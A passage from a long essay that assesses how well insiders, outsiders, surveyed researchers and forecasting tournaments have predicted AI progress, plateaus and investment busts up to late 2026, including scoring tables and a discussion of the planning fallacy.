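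In January 2025 he predicted that within five years nobody in their right mind would use such models as the central part of an AI system. They were still the central part at the end of 2026, but the five years run until January 2030. His broader claim, that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence, has no deadline and is compatible with everything that has happened so far.

Gary Marcus is harder to classify as an insider or outsider. He is a cognitive scientist who founded a machine learning company, sold it to Uber in 2016 and later cofounded a robotics firm with Brooks. He has never built large language models, so the best label for him is adjacent expert. He also has a newsletter and a public reputation as deep learning's leading critic, which would suffer if language models turned out to be sufficient.

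In January 2018 Marcus wrote that deep learning might be approaching a wall, and in March 2022 he published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. The title was wrong as a forecast of a capability plateau. The essay was mostly about the unreliability of neural networks and the need to combine them with symbols and explicit rules. He was right that models would keep inventing facts for years. He can also point out that today's models often run ordinary programs and use proof-checking software to verify their mathematics, although the networks still do most of the work he thought they could not do.

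By late 2025 Marcus was making a more limited claim. In *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, he described himself as "at least modestly bullish" on artificial general intelligence (AGI), but did not expect language models to provide it. Some enthusiasts had expected them to produce AGI by 2025, and he was right that they had not. He also accepted a proper test at the end of 2024, when he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would manage fewer than eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

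Many researchers agreed with LeCun and Marcus about general intelligence. AAAI's March 2025 report on the future of AI research included a survey with 475 respondents, mostly academics. About 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Brooks was one of the 25 researchers who helped prepare the report.

The question was about reaching AGI, not about whether AI would keep improving, though newspapers could easily have presented the result as a forecast of stagnation. The condition also makes the answer hard to score, because companies have since combined scaling with new training methods. If they build AGI, the 76 per cent can say that it took more than scaling. Academics have an interest in this view too, because few universities can afford to train the largest models.

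### The end of pretraining

Companies train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for good answers, such as correct solutions to math problems.

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever told NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, that pretraining "as we know it" would end, because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet. He suggested that agents, synthetic data and more computation when a model answers could come next. Few people knew more about the subject, since he had been OpenAI's chief scientist until that May. He had also just founded a company that planned to find a better way.

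Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the disappointing launch of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 then seemed to confirm such doubts, including among people at AI companies. Outsiders had little other evidence for almost two years. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's own measurements of how well its models could predict text after pretraining alone (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

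The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. For each token in a test text, take the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Then average over all *N* tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR. OpenAI had tested 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on code from its own software. The loss, where lower is better, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. These rates imply that the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2 per cent a year before February 2026 and 17 per cent a year afterwards.

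These figures partly support Sutskever. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes little difference in text prediction between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model that predicted text about as well as GPT-5.5 did in 2026. Making models bigger therefore still worked in early 2025, but at a price few customers wanted to pay.

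Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, reads the same chart as proof that pretraining was not reaching a plateau, as he "kept saying last year" (2025). He is right about the whole period, but OpenAI's curve was almost flat in 2025, apart from GPT-4.5.

Sutskever was wrong if he meant that pretraining would stop giving large gains, but he may still be right if he meant that companies could not keep training bigger models on more of the same web text, because OpenAI has not said exactly what changed. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once, which would mean the long plateau was due to one company's engineering trouble. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model that appeared around the turning point as two years of research coming to fruition together.

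Better data may also matter more than Sutskever implied when he remarked that there is only one internet. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using every combination of training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better collections reduced the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. Researchers had learned to choose and clean text from the same internet. Frontier models use millions of times more computation than these small models did, so the proportions may differ for them.

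The sevenfold figure warrants caution. OpenAI acknowledges that it used a small amount of test text, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. The company also changed, after GPT-4, how it divides text into tokens, which affects comparisons with the earliest models but can hardly explain a change in 2026.

In November 2025 Sutskever went further, saying that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that AI was now returning to an age of research. He expected current methods to keep improving for a while and then peter out before producing a system that learns as well as a person. He thought such a system was 5 to 20 years away. His claim about research looks right so far. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and an early discoverer of the scaling laws, writes that better algorithms have contributed most to the recent growth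 in capabilities. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so the two ages overlap. Current methods have not petered out, and Sutskever did not say when they would.

### Denials of a wall

The heads of the laboratories took the other side. Sam Altman claimed in November 2024 that there was no wall, and Dario Amodei expressed confidence in scaling. Both forecasts were right about AI in general.

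Altman and Sutskever could both have a case, because OpenAI's models were improving quickly even though its pretraining had nearly stopped improving. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI's reasoning model, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference.

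In March 2024, on the first anniversary of GPT-4, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, wrote that the past year would prove "the slowest 12 months of AI progress for quite some time to come". Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, preserved the remark. The forecast has held up well, and it was riskier than denying that progress would stall, because a steady rate of progress would have made it false.

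People who denied that AI was stalling have not always been accurate about dates. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code in three to six months. By September it was doing so for some teams at his company, but not for the software industry. Altman did better in a June 2025 essay, where he said he expected 2026 to bring systems that could work out novel insights.

### Capabilities by the end of 2026

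Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached a record 174, five points above the previous best, according to that month's *Epoch Brief*. Epoch reported in a data note that autumn that the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

The rate of progress roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Reporters, Sutskever and Marcus were therefore announcing diminishing returns at about the time that overall progress sped up. nostalgebraist, the blogger who had found GPT-3 disappointing, looks at the laboratories separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* and finds that OpenAI caused the 2024 acceleration, and that Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. If so, someone watching only Anthropic in 2024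 could have seen steady progress and missed the acceleration at OpenAI.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a forum post, compares the scale to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in ability as going from 115 to 130. A doubled slope therefore does not mean that intelligence is growing twice as fast. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on one of its four measures, a set of unusual programming problems that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Companies had not aimed their recent training at such conditions. At METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

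The forecasts of a plateau still fail, because mathematics provides evidence that does not depend on a scale. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. In November mathematicians and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. In December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and proof-checking software confirmed the main result.

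Dreyfus had expected computers to make little progress on harder proofs, and nobody who forecast a plateau between 2018 and 2025 allowed for results like these. The results also meet Altman's deadline for novel insights. But mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a computer can check the answers. Brooks's robots still cannot climb the steps of a cluttered house, and LeCun's doubts about the physical world should be tested there.

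### Will the investment last?

A bust could still come while the machines improve, as one did in the 1990s. William Eden forecast an AI winter in early 2023, arguing that the systems were too unreliable, would not get much better and might not make enough money. Grunewald (2023) replied in *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, giving a 5 per cent chance of a winter by 2030, which he defined as a fall of at least half in annual global investment in AI. His squared error will be 0.0025 if no such fall comes and about 0.90 if one does. Eden's claim that AI would not get much better has already proved wrong, but the deadline for the fall in investment is more than three years away.

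Senator's 2026 conference paper on the expert systems boom contains the most developed warning. He describes three ways in which the current boom could end:

- disillusionment, when the technology cannot meet inflated expectations and funding dries up
- realism, when the bubble deflates slowly and language models become one tool among many
- explosion, when the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did

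He thinks and hopes that a slow deflation is most likely. He has good evidence of a boom. Companies invested more than $252 billion in AI in 2024, and the number of papers at the AAAI conference with language models in their titles rose from 2 in 2023 to 264 in 2025. He also cites a finding that 95 per cent of companies' pilot projects with generative AI were failing. Yet he points out that some of the world's richest corporations now make the specialised hardware, whereas in the 1980s manufacturers produced it in small amounts, mainly for research laboratories.

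Senator gives no date or probability, and his three endings cover almost everything that could happen, so the paper is more useful as a guide to what to watch for than as a forecast. A crash in 2027 would not make Piekniewski right, because anyone who had acted on his warning would have missed nine years of growth.

| Forecaster | Closeness | Stake | Claim | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
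| Piekniewski, 2018 | Insider in computer vision | Promoted a rival design | Bust: deep learning does not scale, and a winter is coming | Wrong about scaling; false alarm about the winter |
| Brooks, 2018 | Insider in robotics, adjacent on language models | Robot companies | Limits of a method: something beyond deep learning emerges in 2023–27 | Right date, but it was more deep learning |
| Brooks, 2024 | As above | As above | Bust: a winter may be near | False alarm so far |
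| Brooks, 2026 | As above | As above | Bust: doubts that the investment will pay off within ten years | Unresolved |
| LeCun, 2022–25 | Insider in deep learning, adjacent on language models | Rival method, later his own company | Limits of a method and no general intelligence | Wrong about the table; the rest unresolved |
| Marcus, 2022 | Adjacent | Reputation as a critic | Plateau: deep learning is hitting a wall | Wrong |
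| Marcus, 2025 | Adjacent | As above | No general intelligence from language models | Unresolved |
| AAAI respondents, 2025 | Mixed, mostly academic | Little access to large-scale computing | No general intelligence from scaling alone | Unresolved |
| Sutskever, 2024 | Recent insider | New company seeking another method | Limits of a method: pretraining as we know it will end | Right about a flat stretch at OpenAI; large gains later returned |
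| Sutskever, 2025 | Insider | As above | Limits of a method: current training will peter out | Unresolved |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Insider | Job at OpenAI | No plateau: faster progress ahead | Right |
| Altman and Amodei, 2024 | Insiders | Raising billions | No plateau | Right |
| Grunewald, 2023 | Outsider | None obvious | Bust: 5 per cent chance of a winter by 2030 | Unresolved |
| Senator, 2026 | Adjacent | None obvious | Bust: the boom will probably deflate slowly | Unresolved |

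### Unreleased models

Staff at the laboratories see models months before anyone else. Suppose a company's best internal model is six months ahead of anything the public can use. With the top score rising by 14 points a year, an outsider would be judging the field from a score about 7 points too low, which is more than the gap between the last two records. The delay can ruin a six-month forecast but hardly matters for a ten-year one.

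Outsiders can also misunderstand how companies achieved their results. Kaplan writes that public estimates of the computation used to train Claude models have typically been too high. Someone relying on those estimates would attribute too much of the progress to spending, and might therefore expect progress to stop when money ran short.

But outsiders cannot check what the staff say, and the staff gain if people believe them. Suppose a company's head would deny a wall 95 per cent of the time if there were none and 85 per cent of the time if there were one. For someone who had put the chance of a stall at 20 per cent, the denial reduces it to

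(0.2 × 0.85) / (0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.18.

Altman was right in 2024, but his statement gave investors hardly any new reason to agree with him. A pessimistic insider can be easier to believe, unless he is raising money for an alternative, like Sutskever.

Independent reviewers with access to secret information are a partial solution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say that redactions had occurred, but readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

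Even people with full access to the evidence disagree. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), found more generally that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive. The report recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the companies whose futures they predict, though with complete independence they would lose access to the data.

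The timing of disclosures can also mislead people. Pachocki writes that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gave competitors a clearer picture of the company, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. His reason may be sincere, but OpenAI kept the figures private while its pretraining progress was almost flat, when they would have supported reports of a slowdown, and released them nine months after progress had picked up. An outsider who took the company's silence in 2024 or 2025 as a bad sign would have been right that pretraining had slowed, but wrong to think that AI progress as a whole had.

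## Do surveys and forecasting tournaments show that experts forecast AI better?

Famous forecasters are a poor sample, so researchers have also compared whole groups. They have collected old predictions, surveyed AI researchers, and put the same questions to experts and skilled generalists. In a 2022 tournament, the experts gave higher probabilities than the generalists to the AI progress that followed. But that result comes from four related questions, and hardly anyone has asked either group directly whether progress will stall.

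### The 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) made the best-known comparison in *How We're Predicting AI*. They used 257 predictions dating back to 1950, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute had gathered. Of these, 95 were about when a machine would match human intelligence. Armstrong reduced each to a single date, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

The paper counted 62 of the predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. About 34 per cent of the expert predictions and 39 per cent of the non-expert ones put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. The paper called the two sets "indistinguishable", and 15 older predictions that had already failed looked much the same. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the finding in 2014.

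The comparison was a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. It did have a column for how each person made their prediction, and one of the eight possible entries was "expert authority". *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016) points out that this entry appears 62 times, the same as the number of supposed experts. Sotala agreed that someone must have misread the column.

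"Expert authority" seems to have meant that a prediction relied on an expert's unexplained judgement. An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, while a journalist who relied on researchers counted as an expert. The experts included Brad Darrach, who wrote *Life*'s article about Shakey, but not Marcus Hutter, who works on the mathematical theory of general AI. Rodney Brooks and four other people appeared in both groups.

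Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them. In the table, general AI researchers are those trying to build human-level AI.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| General AI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups clearly differ, but the figures don't show which was most accurate. A prediction made in 2010 for 25 years ahead isn't due until 2035. The differences also don't match how closely each group worked on AI, since futurists were much more hopeful than ordinary AI researchers. Armstrong himself called the data "incredibly sparse".

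The error doesn't undermine the paper's other main argument. People develop good judgement when they get quick, clear feedback, but someone who predicts human-level AI in 20 years may get none for 20 years. Predictions about smaller achievements are easier to learn from and to score.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts guessed in *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) that public statements are more optimistic than survey answers, though by less than a decade, because people choose whether to publish a prediction. A survey, like Michie's 1972 poll, can reach researchers who would never have published a forecast.

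*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, of whom 352 replied. The researchers asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answers gave an even chance within 45 years. They asked others when machines could take over every occupation, and the combined answers gave an even chance within 122 years, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks.

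The gap remained in 2023, when 2,778 researchers answered a similar survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an even chance that AI will be able to do all tasks by 2047 and all occupations by 2116. The form of the question also affected the forecasts. When researchers were given a probability and asked for a year, the even chance for all tasks was 17 years away, compared with 34 years when they were given years and asked for probabilities.

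The 2023 paper accepts that such large effects count against the forecasts' accuracy. They also make any accuracy score depend partly on how the question was asked. Levermore (2023), who scored the 2016 survey for AI Impacts, gives the example of a machine writing a top-forty song. The median respondent gave an even chance of this within ten years, but respondents asked for the probability at ten years said 27.5 per cent. If no machine manages it in time, the squared errors are 0.25 and 0.08. If one does, they are 0.25 and 0.53. The respondents therefore look much more accurate under one version of the question than the other, and which version favours them depends on the outcome.

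In the 2016 survey, neither seniority nor citation count predicted when a researcher expected machines to do everything. Where researchers had studied as undergraduates mattered far more. Those who had studied in Asia gave a 50% chance of this within 30 years, and those who had studied in North America within 74 years. Technical knowledge seems unlikely to explain a gap that large, since many of the Asian respondents were by then working or studying elsewhere.

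Non-experts do not differ from experts in any consistent direction. In a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, AI experts gave machines an even chance of doing everything by 2061, roboticists said 2065, and non-experts said 2039. But Armstrong's "others" were the most doubtful of his four groups. A member of the public who answers a survey may have little in common with a philosopher who publishes a prediction.

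Researchers also changed their minds abruptly. The year by which they gave AI an even chance of being able to do all tasks barely moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060, but by the autumn of 2023 it was 2047. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out between the last two surveys, so most of the field seems to have revised its expectations after seeing the products, much as the public did.

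Only 21 per cent of the researchers approached in 2016 replied, and 15 per cent in 2023. The 2016 team checked 399 non-respondents and found they differed little from respondents in seniority or citations. That rules out some kinds of bias, but enthusiasts may still have been more willing to answer.

### Which milestones came on time?

In the 2016 survey, researchers also forecast 32 narrower achievements, from folding laundry to winning at poker. Levermore checked them in February 2023, about six and a half years later. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine to have happened by then, and judged that ten had.

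The researchers' Brier score was 0.21. Levermore calculated that it would have been worse if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (0.27) or to come 1.5 times as fast (0.29), which suggests they judged the overall pace about right. When he shuffled the forecasts at random among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, so they also had some idea which tasks were harder.

A score of 0.21 is still not impressive. Ten of the 32 milestones (31 per cent) had happened, so a forecast of 31 per cent for every task would also have scored 0.31 × 0.69 ≈ 0.21. Nobody could have known that rate in 2016, and Levermore's method was slightly harsh because he rounded most probabilities down. But the researchers' detailed knowledge of the tasks gave them no advantage over someone who knew only how many would succeed.

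More of the dates can now be checked. The table uses the median answers that Levermore lists for 2016, and the combined forecast for 2023.

| Survey | Task | Even chance by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Win at the video game *Angry Birds* | 2020 | Late; not done by February 2023 |
| 2016 | Fold laundry as well as people | End of 2021 | Late; not done by February 2023 |
| 2016 | Translate as well as a bilingual person | 2023 | About on time |
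| 2016 | Write good Python code | 2026 | Early; done by February 2023 |
| 2016 | Win the Putnam, a mathematics contest for American and Canadian students | 2051 | Early; 2025 |
| 2016 | Find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | Early; 2026 |
| 2023 | Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics | 2050 | Early; 2026 |

Researchers expected progress too soon in robotics and some games, and too late in writing, programming and mathematics. The combined 2016 forecast expected AI to write school essays by 2026, but GPT-4 could do so about three years earlier. The forecast expected AI to drive trucks by 2027. Aurora began driverless deliveries in Texas in 2025, but on a limited route, which falls well short of automating the job.

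The largest errors were in mathematics. In November 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's Putnam paper, on which the best student had scored 90. In 2016 the median researcher had put the chance of this happening by 2031 at only 10 per cent. The implied probability for 2025 was therefore below 10 per cent, and the squared error was above 0.81.

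The respondents to the 2023 survey had less excuse for their error, because they had already seen GPT-4. They gave AI an even chance of solving a famous open problem within 27 years, and it took three. They had published at leading AI conferences, but few of them can have known how the large companies would use reinforcement learning on mathematics.

### Experts against superforecasters

We can tell whether outsiders forecast better than researchers only if both groups answer the same questions. Surveys of researchers leave out outsiders, but the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included both groups. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people. About half were experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The rest were superforecasters, generalists who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments. Most of them had earned the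 title by finishing in the top 2 per cent in one year of a forecasting contest on world affairs sponsored by an American intelligence agency.

Participants worked through four stages, according to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They earned rewards for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. They stopped updating their answers on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

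By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. Four of the results concerned AI. Three were scores on standard tests: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects; and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages. The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table gives the probabilities that each group had put on what happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

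| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

For the Olympiad, the squared errors are

experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84

superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95.

The experts scored better than the superforecasters, but both groups scored far worse than a forecast of 50 per cent would have. The gap between the groups also looks smaller in Brier scores than in betting odds. The experts thought the gold medal nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters did, so a bet between the groups at any odds between their two forecasts would have made the experts a large profit.

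All four results went the same way, and this matters a great deal. Suppose outcomes of this kind really happen with frequency *q*. A forecaster who always says *p* has an expected Brier score of

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The second part is the same for everybody, so the forecaster whose *p* is closer to *q* scores better. The experts' average of 24.6 per cent therefore beats the superforecasters' 9.7 per cent if more than about 17 per cent of such surprises come true, and loses if fewer do. All four came true, which favours the experts, but the same advance in language models lay behind all the results, so they are closer to one or two observations than to four.

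The tournament's questions about climate technology suggest another reason for caution. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also forecast that almost twice as much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air as superforecasters did, and both forecasts were far too high. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. This pattern would appear if specialists were simply more optimistic about technology.

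Across all scored questions, experts answering in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. A sample of the educated public was 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the typical participant. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, much more than choosing between experts and superforecasters did.

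It is also unclear how many of the experts were insiders. The institute recruited people who knew about threats to humanity, and someone can be an expert on the dangers of AI without having built an AI system. Many were probably adjacent experts.

Forecasters might have looked too bold in a period of slower AI progress. Coefficient Giving (2023), a grant-making organisation, describes a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts. The analysis found weak and inconclusive signs that the crowd had expected faster progress than occurred. Metaculus says in its own review that its AI forecasts robustly beat naive guesses, but the review does not compare people who work on AI with people who don't.

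### The monthly panel

The institute began a larger comparison, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025. It asks experts, superforecasters and the public new questions every month and will run for three years. The first white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), describes 339 experts. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) lists them as 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

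So at most 152 of the 339 could be insiders, and only 20 are listed as working for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Profession made little difference to the answers. The institute made 408 comparisons between the four kinds of expert and found a statistically significant difference in 32, when chance alone would produce about 20. Answers varied much more among computer scientists, and among economists, than between the two groups.

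One of the panel's long-range questions was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a prize of a million dollars. The median expert said 60 per cent, a quarter said more than 81 per cent and another quarter said less than 30. The question was settled 14 years early, in November 2026, when one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI. The squared error is 0.16 for the median expert, 0.04 for someone who said 81 per cent and 0.49 for someone who said 30, so the choice of expert mattered far more than the decision to rely on one.

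The panel has also been too cautious about programming. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best score on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that this meant five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had solved three between them. The forecast was still about five years too slow, but on such a short test, solving two more problems raises the score by about 13 percentage points.

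In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of software task that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time, as METR measures it. The best model then could complete tasks that take a person an hour and a half. For the end of the year, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. METR tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos on 8 May, before the survey had closed, and measured a length of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

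By then superforecasters had become less cautious than experts on this measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, and experts by 2030. The institute had also asked both groups to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Over nine months, the experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39, which closed about half of the gap between them. Superforecasters may have started with less knowledge of AI but responded more readily to new evidence. They also had further to move, because they had been more wrong about AI in 2022.

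### Probabilities of slow progress

Almost none of these questions tests a forecast that AI progress will stall. The 2016 survey asked researchers whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of their careers, and 67 per cent said the second and 10 per cent the first. Few of them, then, saw a slowdown two years before Piekniewski announced an AI winter, but the question was about past progress. Sarma and colleagues complain that the study of AI timelines lacks forecasts with known outcomes, and the shortage is worse for forecasts of stalls.

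The panel came closest in its first survey, which described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress up to the end of 2030. The white paper originally reported that the average expert saw a 28 per cent chance that progress would "plateau at close-to-current levels" and a 23 per cent chance of the rapid scenario. Someone who saw only these figures might conclude that experts thought a plateau more likely than rapid progress.

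The survey asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened, so their answers were not probabilities of the scenarios themselves. Suppose one expert sees a 28 per cent chance of a plateau so obvious that the whole panel would choose "slow", and otherwise expects nobody to choose it. Another is certain that progress will continue, but expects 28 per cent of the panel to be unimpressed and choose "slow". Both should answer 28 per cent. Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out the problem, and the institute corrected its wording.

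Even the slow scenario assumed continued progress. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and write a song as good as a record company's. Household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Anyone who expected AI to stop improving in 2025 would have had to choose this scenario, because the survey offered nothing slower.

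The typical expert probably took slow progress seriously but did not expect it to be the general verdict. Even if we treat 28 per cent as a rough probability, it would be a poor basis for calling the panel wrong, because the squared error would be only 0.08 if progress turned out not to be slow. By late 2026 the slow-progress scenario already looked too pessimistic about science, since in it AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, though it may still prove too optimistic about household robots.

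The low probabilities in the 2022 tournament were not forecasts that AI would stall, either. Superforecasters gave an average probability of about 90 per cent to outcomes other than the ones that occurred, but AI still improved in most of those outcomes. Someone who expects a test score to rise by ten points and sees it rise by forty has underestimated progress but has not predicted that it would stop.

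The institute also compared the tournament's participants with a formula that always predicted a plateau, with every quantity staying as it was. Individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat it over the 38 questions as a whole. The formula did well because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen, or things that change slowly. It would have done badly on the AI tests, where scores rose further than either group expected. Someone who always predicts no change can therefore have a good overall record and still be wrong about a fast-changing field like AI.

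The panel's answers give limited evidence about the chance of a financial bust. In late 2025 the median expert expected the capacity of the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030, which would be unlikely if spending collapsed for long. Yet some participants described the construction as a bubble. The median expert also gave a 25 per cent chance that leading AI companies would be worth $13 million or less per employee in 2026, compared with $14.2 million when the survey began. A drop to $13 million would be a fall of about 8 per cent, far milder than what happened to the makers of Lisp machines, and a company could produce it just by hiring more people.

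## Does closeness to the work bias a forecast, and in which direction?

The surveys and tournaments found fairly small differences between insiders and outsiders, but two groups with similar records can still make opposite mistakes. Studies of students and stock analysts suggest that people expect too much of projects they are close to. Outsiders tend to be too gloomy about other people's projects, and AI's builders have often been just as gloomy about rival methods. Neither tendency is strong enough to predict who will be wrong about a particular stall.

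### Optimism about one's own projects

People who know that most projects run late still tend to believe that their own will go to plan, a mistake called the planning fallacy. For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were finishing their theses. On average, the students expected to need 33.9 more days but took 55.5, excluding four who still had not finished two semesters later. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and more than half missed even that date.

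The predictions were still useful for comparing students, since those who expected to take longer usually did (the correlation was 0.77). The AI researchers who answered the 2016 survey likewise had some idea which tasks were harder, although they got many of the dates wrong.

In a later experiment, 123 observers predicted when 41 other students would finish a computer assignment. Each observer saw one student's deadline and prediction, along with the student's plans, past completion times, or both. The students expected to take 5.5 days and took 6.8, while the observers expected 8.5. The students' errors averaged 1.8 days and the observers' 2.7, a difference that chance could explain. Almost half the observers mentioned the student's past record in explaining their forecasts, compared with one of the 41 students. The observers took more of an outside view, which removed the optimism but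 did not make their forecasts more accurate.

Reminding students of their own record did not help much either. In another experiment, students recalled that they usually finished such work about a day before the deadline, but they were still too optimistic about the next assignment. The optimism disappeared only when the researchers made them work out how their usual problems might affect the assignment. Even then the typical error was as large as before, because more students now named a date that was too late. *Backward planning*, a later paper on the subject, notes that psychologists have since found the same optimism in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks.

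Many of the missed deadlines in AI look like examples of the planning fallacy. Simon, Gelernter and Reifler predicted success for work that they or their colleagues were doing, and all three were far too early. Bar-Hillel's forecasts show both sides of the bias, since he was sceptical about other people's plans for fully automatic translation but too hopeful about the combination of computers and human editors that he favoured.

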